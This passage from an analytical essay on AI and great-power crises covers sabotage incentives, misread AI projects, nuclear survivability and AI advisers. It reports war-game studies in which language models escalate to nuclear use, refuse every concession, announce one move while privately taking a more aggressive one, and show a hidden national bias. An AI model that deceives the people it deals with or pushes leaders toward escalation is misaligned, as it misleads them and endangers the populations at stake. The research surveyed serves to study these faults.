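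A variation on the earlier example of two states that dispute territory worth 100 shows why sabotage is more likely than war. Peace gives each of them 50, and war gives each 30. Suppose one state thinks there is a chance *p* that its rival will gain a lead in AI that would leave it with nothing. Waiting is then worth 50(1 − p), so war looks better only if *p* is above 40 per cent. If war would cost it 60 instead of 20, because the rival has nuclear weapons, fighting is worth −10 and waiting is always better. Sabotage that costs 5 and has an even chance of stopping the rival is worth

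50(1 − p/2) − 5,

which is better than waiting whenever *p* is above 20 per cent.

These figures are invented. A government that feared for its survival would expect to lose much more than the territory, and might then choose war even against a nuclear-armed rival. The example also assumes that sabotage does little harm to the attacker, which would be untrue if the victim identified the attacker and retaliated.

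Theft is another alternative to attack, since a state that can steal its rival's models has less reason to bomb them. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported that AI companies were generally thought to have reached only the second or third of five cybersecurity levels, the fifth of which would keep out the most capable governments. Stronger security at these companies would protect against many dangers, but it could make an attack more likely.

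Private companies develop most advanced AI. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China's leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use AGI built by an American company. They might also prefer to let the Americans develop it first and then use it more effectively themselves. Either would make a Chinese attack less likely. If the US government took over the leading projects, as it took over nuclear research in the 1940s, Beijing would have more reason to see them as a military threat.

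If governments believe that controllable AI will soon give one of them a decisive lead, we should expect theft and covert sabotage long before any open attack. We should also expect very few open attacks on states with a secure nuclear deterrent. A missile strike on such a state's data centres would count against this prediction. So would a long period in which one state was clearly pulling ahead and its rivals neither stole from it nor tried to slow it down.

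### Mistaking ordinary work for a bid for dominance

In 1983 the Soviet General Staff believed it would recognise a real NATO order to fire. AI development has no equally clear warning sign. A company that buys 100,000 chips and starts a long training run may be developing medicines, weapons or both, and may not yet know what the model will be able to do.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in Kreps and colleagues that external signs alone are unlikely to show whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work. Two other contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explain that inspections would be hard to arrange because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies make military systems recognisable, for example by using separate hardware. This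 might help with finished weapons, but much less with a general model that its owners have not yet put to any use.

Governments would usually have more time than Soviet leaders expected to have in 1983, because training a large model takes weeks or months. A worried government could ask questions, send envoys and compare sources before acting. Leaders may also avoid great risks while they are unsure how large or near the danger is, as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes.

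In Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer because everyone would know where they stood. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages developers to cut corners. Controllable AI would answer part of his objection, but the Cuban crisis raises a different problem for Kreps, which is that knowing where you stand is not reassuring if you are losing. Khrushchev sent the missiles partly because everyone had learned how far behind the Soviet Union was.

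Controllable AI would prevent one kind of misunderstanding, because an AI system could not break into another country's military network unless its owner intended it. However, a government whose AI was caught there could no longer plausibly blame a malfunction, and its rival would have more reason to treat every intrusion as deliberate. A private company might also use its AI to break in without its government's knowledge, and foreign officials might assume that the government had ordered it.

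The United States and China have begun to discuss some of these problems. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that they had held their first dialogue, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Two days later, Xinhua announced that they would meet again in November and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House described the channel in almost the same words, but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

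The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that the two governments also planned to share methods of testing advanced models. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quoted Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as saying the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. These details matter because a warning can fail to reach the people who need it, as Norway's did in 1995.

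A channel for incidents is most useful when something has gone wrong with a model, a danger that controllable AI would largely remove. It would help less with a training run that was going as planned. For that, governments would need something closer to the 1988 agreement on notice of missile launches. Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests giving notice of major new models and large increases in capability. Notice would make surprises rarer, though it would not prove that a project was peaceful. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they need to. The nuclear hotline supports their case, since the superpowers left it unused in the weeks before the 1967 war.

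As AI becomes more important to national power, we should expect governments to mistake some commercial projects for military ones and put their own forces or cyber units on alert. These false alarms should be more common than real attempts at domination. Several large, unannounced advances that caused no unusual activity among rival forces would be evidence against the first prediction, although the public might not learn about an alert for decades. The second prediction would be wrong if later records showed that most of the alarming projects really were attempts at domination.

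### Small attacks under nuclear cover

Pakistan's generals sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999 because they thought India would not risk a major war to remove them. AI could give other governments more opportunities to take the same gamble. James Fearon, whose bargaining theory of war appeared earlier, argues in Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival, however good its drones were. But the first state to use AGI well in battle might seize marginal territory that the rival would not fight a nuclear war to keep. He compares this to Azerbaijan's use of drones in conquering Nagorno-Karabakh. He also mentions a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan in which better targeting disables American forces early on.

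Fearon expects AI to help defenders more in the end, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can find them. He adds that if both sides could penetrate each other's computer systems, neither could be sure that a complicated operation would work, which might discourage them from starting one. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on the two sides having similar AI. A state with a temporary lead may act before it loses that lead, as Pakistan's army acted before Indian troops returned to their posts.

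Cyberattacks and small drones could also blur the limits that help contain such conflicts. At Kargil, India could order its pilots to stay behind the Line of Control, but there is no equivalent line for an attack that shuts down a port's computers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that autonomous weapons would let armed forces do great damage without obviously crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim felt it had to use military force to stop the attacks.

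With controllable AI, a drone would not cross a border its commander had told it to respect, and attacks would be less likely to hit unintended targets. But a leader who trusts his weapons to stop where he tells them may be more willing to use them. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which investing in safety can increase the overall risk, because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner. The model was not about border raids, but its reasoning is similar. Controllable AI also does not guarantee that the victim will respond as the attacker expects.

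Obedient AI might also change who can start a conflict. The four generals who planned Kargil hid the plan from most of their colleagues, but they still needed hundreds of soldiers to occupy the posts. A small group that controlled AI-directed weapons would need fewer people to cooperate, so fewer people could object or warn the prime minister. Making AI obey its owners also would not settle who its owners should be when an army and a civilian government disagree.

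This suggests that controllable AI would lead to more limited attacks between nuclear-armed states, mostly ones that are cheap, deniable or easy to stop, and that the victims would usually respond in a limited way too. We should doubt this if nuclear-armed states acquired capable AI weapons and attacked each other less often than before. If victims regularly responded with full-scale war, limited attacks might still become more common for a while, but nuclear deterrence would not be protecting the attackers as they expected.

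### Making nuclear forces easier to find

The dangers described so far leave nuclear deterrence intact, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI could weaken it. AI might combine data from satellites, sonar and other sensors to locate missiles and submarines that are now hard to find. Autonomous weapons might then quickly destroy them or the command posts that control them. AI could also shorten the time leaders have to decide.

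Fearon replies in Kreps and colleagues that an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously, without ever being able to rehearse. The defender could use decoys, choose routes at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, it could move them into large lakes. A state could also get around missile defences by delivering a bomb by undersea drone or smuggling it in. Fearon concludes that no government is likely to be highly confident of disarming a well-prepared nuclear rival.

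He is probably right about this, but a state can become frightened long before its rival is confident. Suppose it has 200 warheads, each with a 5 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack. On average, ten would survive. If AI cut that chance to 1 per cent, an average of two would survive, and the chance that none did would be

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

The attacker would still face an 87 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation, which ought to deter nearly anyone. But the defender, once nearly certain that it could retaliate, would now face a one in eight chance that it could not. The calculation assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. A single method that revealed every submarine, or disabled the command system, would make it more likely that the defender could not retaliate at all.

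A frightened government could respond by building more warheads, keeping missiles ready to launch, or allowing more officers to fire if the capital were destroyed. Fearon acknowledges that such measures could be dangerous. Keeping missiles ready increases the risk that a false warning leads to a launch, and allowing more officers to fire increases the risk of unauthorised use. Hiding bombs in a rival's ports would be worse, because they would be hard to guard and impossible to explain if found. AI that worked perfectly could therefore bring back technical dangers that engineers spent decades reducing.

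Soviet fears in 1983 were largely about what American technology might do later, which is a reason not to rely on the number of weapons that would survive an attack to keep leaders calm. Similarly, a government might change its nuclear forces because of what it expected a rival's AI to achieve.

Controllable AI would do little about this. It would stop an AI system in a nuclear command post from acting against its instructions, but a program that tracks submarines threatens their owner when it works as intended. AI also has no proven equivalent of second-strike capability yet, so a state cannot be sure that its AI would survive an attack by a rival's AI and be able to retaliate. Nuclear-armed states can fall back on their nuclear weapons, but others would have to rely on an ally or consider building their own.

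Nuclear-armed states will therefore probably start to enlarge their forces, hide them or put them on higher alert in response to AI well before anyone could carry out a disarming strike. Russia is a partial precedent, since it appears to have developed a nuclear-powered torpedo partly because it worried about American missile defences, even though these could not stop a large attack. The prediction about AI would be wrong if AI made submarines and mobile missiles much easier to track and their owners did not change the size, deployment or alert level of their forces over the following decade.

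## Would AI advisers make leaders handle crises better?

The strongest reason to doubt that crises over AI would resemble the nuclear crises of 1962, 1983 and 1999 is that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, can advise leaders. If leaders came close to war because they knew too little or reasoned badly, AI that obeyed them might remove much of the danger by correcting their mistakes. Good advice could probably have prevented some of those mistakes. But it would not have settled the underlying disputes, and leaders could also have used it to take risks more skilfully.

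### Solving politics by being smarter

The objection comes from the reader of Casper's essay who thought being smarter would solve most coordination problems. The reader wrote that if people can control or align powerful AI, "the gameboard for both global coordination and building institutions completely changes", and expected this to happen within a few decades.

Casper replied that the disagreement seemed to depend on whether AI would become so powerful that ordinary institutions lost control and a small regime took over the world. He thought this unlikely and warned that people could use the idea to justify harmful actions. The reader answered that the argument required only that AI help people solve coordination problems, not that a small regime take over. Casper did not respond to that point, so the main objection remains unanswered.

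Researchers can use nuclear history to identify past mistakes that better advice might have prevented, and they have begun to test how existing AI models behave in simulated crises. But they cannot use that history to test a claim about systems far more capable than any person.

### Models playing leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 games in all. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time.

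The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model was told that this was an accident. Twelve games had a deadline.

The table shows how often each model reached a given level of escalation. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Nuclear use on the battlefield or beyond | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
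|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The differences between models are weak evidence because there were so few games. Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 in the first column is three games. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a lesser choice.

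Threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear moves, which included threats and alerts as well as strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing. The Cuban crisis, by contrast, ended through two concessions, Khrushchev's withdrawal and Kennedy's promise to remove the Jupiters.

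The design of the game probably encouraged this. Every match produced a winner, and in at least one scenario the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. Deadlines also seemed to make nuclear use much more likely. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its appearances without a deadline and in all of those with one, though Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that included them.

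A model can describe a danger well without acting to avoid it, which bears directly on the claim that being smarter solves coordination problems. In one game, Claude identified a security dilemma in its written reasoning and de-escalated. In another, it described a dangerous spiral just as clearly but chose a large nuclear campaign because backing down would encourage every other rival.

### Models answering one question at a time

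*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and simpler test. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI started with 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences about the threat. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses.

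In the escalation scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force less than 2 per cent of the time. They chose to threaten it 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

This looks very different from Payne's result, although GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Repetition explains some of the gap. A 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn becomes a 28 per cent chance over 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games. That is still far below the rates he found, so the rest of the gap probably comes from the stories, the deadlines and opponents who kept escalating.

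The answers were also inconsistent, so a leader who asked the same question twice could get very different advice. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

The models' advice also varied by country. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference may reflect the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

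That follow-up also let models reject the listed options and propose their own. On arms control, 14 of 24 answers did so, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. The models' refusal to concede in Payne's games may therefore depend more on the task than on any fixed tendency.

### Are models more aggressive than people?

Studies differ on whether AI is more aggressive than people in simulated crises. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared 107 national security experts with players simulated by AI models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected the models' answers. But *Artificial Instinct*, from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a simulated conflict over Taiwan in which the people kept escalating and the AI played defensively.

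Later games have not settled the matter. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (June 2026) describes a game in which an AI-run Russian team kept up effective pressure on players from NATO countries. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson had AI players represent two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, and they answer the title's question with "We Don't Know".

Newer models can have new faults. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery if this would save 1,000 of their own country's civilians and kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China in the same scenario. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. An adviser with such a hidden preference would not count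 as controllable AI, because a Chinese leader would not get what he asked for.

Users can also change how aggressive a model is. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that rewording the instructions and adjusting a setting that controls randomness had a large effect on escalation. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. If AI were fully controllable, its aggressiveness would depend largely on the leader and staff who set it up, so the average aggressiveness of today's models would be a poor forecast of how aggressive it would be.

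### Advising is not the same as deciding

These experiments mostly measure how a model plays a leader or which option it recommends, and do not measure how a leader decides after hearing a model's advice. Advising is the more realistic role for AI, because Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of them.

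In 1962, many of Kennedy's advisers argued for bombing Cuba, but he chose a blockade. Someone who had tested only the advisers might have predicted an air strike.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that war games run with language models should not inform military planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, and that for now they should be used to find faults in the models. This is a sensible reading of Payne's results, which are good reason not to let these models command anything but much weaker evidence on whether a president would be better off consulting one.

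Researchers have mainly studied how advice affects people making ordinary decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people worked on problems from economics and related fields. The AI tended to favour what people were already inclined to do, but this did not necessarily distort their final choices. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when their choices had real rewards, although people preferred the AI and rated it as more flattering.

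If leaders reacted the same way, AI advisers would make crises neither much better nor much worse. But leaders in a crisis have staffs, secrets and little time, so they may respond differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) comes closer to military conditions by comparing cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public in a target identification exercise. The cadets' training seemed to help them use the exercise's algorithm appropriately, though the study could not prove this.

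Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect AI advice to do more harm than good. They argue that current AI could amplify leaders' blind spots, overwhelm them with information and speed up escalation. The experiments on ordinary decisions give only limited support to the claim about blind spots, and they did not test the other two under pressure close to that of a crisis.

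### Which failings could advice have corrected?

The leaders in the crises of 1962, 1983 and 1999 lacked information, held wrong beliefs about their rivals, and had truly conflicting goals. Advice could help with some of these problems much more than others.

| | Missing information | Wrong or doubtful beliefs | Conflicting aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Washington did not know about the nuclear torpedoes or short-range warheads | Khrushchev thought Kennedy would accept the missiles | Castro's survival and the balance of missiles |
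| 1983 | Western leaders did not know how alarmed Moscow might be | KGB analysts treated American superiority as a sign of intent to attack | Whether NATO would deploy the Pershing II |
| 1999 | Sharif may not have known what his army was doing with its missiles | Pakistan's planners expected foreign governments to help them | Control of Kashmir |

AI would help most when a government already has the information but has not put it together. Before the Cuban missile crisis, a system that had read every CIA file could have pointed out that the Soviet Union had stationed missiles in East Germany. It could also have pressed Kennedy's advisers about the photograph of a rocket launcher able to fire nuclear weapons. It could not have learned about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes from American files.

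More information would not always have made leaders more cautious. Knowing how far the Soviet warheads were from their launchers could have encouraged Kennedy to bomb Cuba, and Perroots might have recommended an alert in 1983 if he had known more.

Advice can correct a wrong belief only if the leader hears it and accepts it. Khrushchev's deputy and his foreign minister both warned him about Cuba, but he went ahead. General Statsenko's report that the palm trees would not hide the missiles apparently never reached him. An AI adviser with access to that report might have convinced him that the Americans would discover the missiles before the weapons were ready. He might then have openly sent troops and conventional arms instead, and there would have been no missile crisis.

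This is the best historical example in favour of Casper's reader, but it works only if the defence minister, who had silenced a human adviser with a kick, would have let the system see the report.

Better computing would have helped less with Project RYaN, the KGB's early attempt at computer-aided warning. A more capable system might have questioned the analysts' assumptions, but one that only followed its instructions would have measured the American lead more accurately and raised the same alarm. At Kargil, an AI adviser to Pakistan's generals could reasonably have misjudged the American reaction, since Indian diplomats did too.

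### An adviser that serves only its leader

Even a perfectly informed leader can want something a rival will not give up. An adviser could still look for a trade, as Lippmann did in 1962, and AI might find one sooner than a human would.

However, the main difficulty is often that each side has a reason to hide how much it would accept, not that a bargain is hard to find. *LLMs as trusted mediators* adds that even failed talks can give away secrets. An AI mediator could help by learning both sides' limits and revealing only whether a deal was possible. But both governments would have to trust it, and an AI that obeys one of them would not be neutral.

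An obedient adviser would also help its leader do dangerous things well. It could have told Khrushchev how to camouflage the missile sites until more of them were ready. It could have helped four Pakistani generals plan the Kargil operation and hide it from their colleagues.

Accurate estimates of danger could make leaders more cautious or less. The cautious leader from the earlier example will accept any risk of war below 0.5 per cent. Suppose nine confrontations in ten carry a risk of 0.2 per cent and the tenth carries 2 per cent, but he cannot tell them apart. The average risk is 0.38 per cent, so he enters them all. An adviser that identified the dangerous one would let him avoid it, cutting the average risk across all ten to 0.18 per cent.

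Now suppose half of the confrontations carry the higher risk. The average risk is 1.1 per cent, so without an adviser he stays out of them all. With an adviser, he enters the safer half, and his average risk rises from zero to 0.1 per cent (assuming that staying out carries no risk of war). Good advice would prevent him from taking a risk by mistake, but he could still take risks he considered worthwhile.

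A leader's rival would probably have an AI adviser too. In Payne's games, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels, 70 per cent of its moves were more aggressive than announced, and its opponents did not adapt. Better advisers might be harder to fool but would also be better at bluffing, and a government that knew this might not believe a sincere offer to withdraw.
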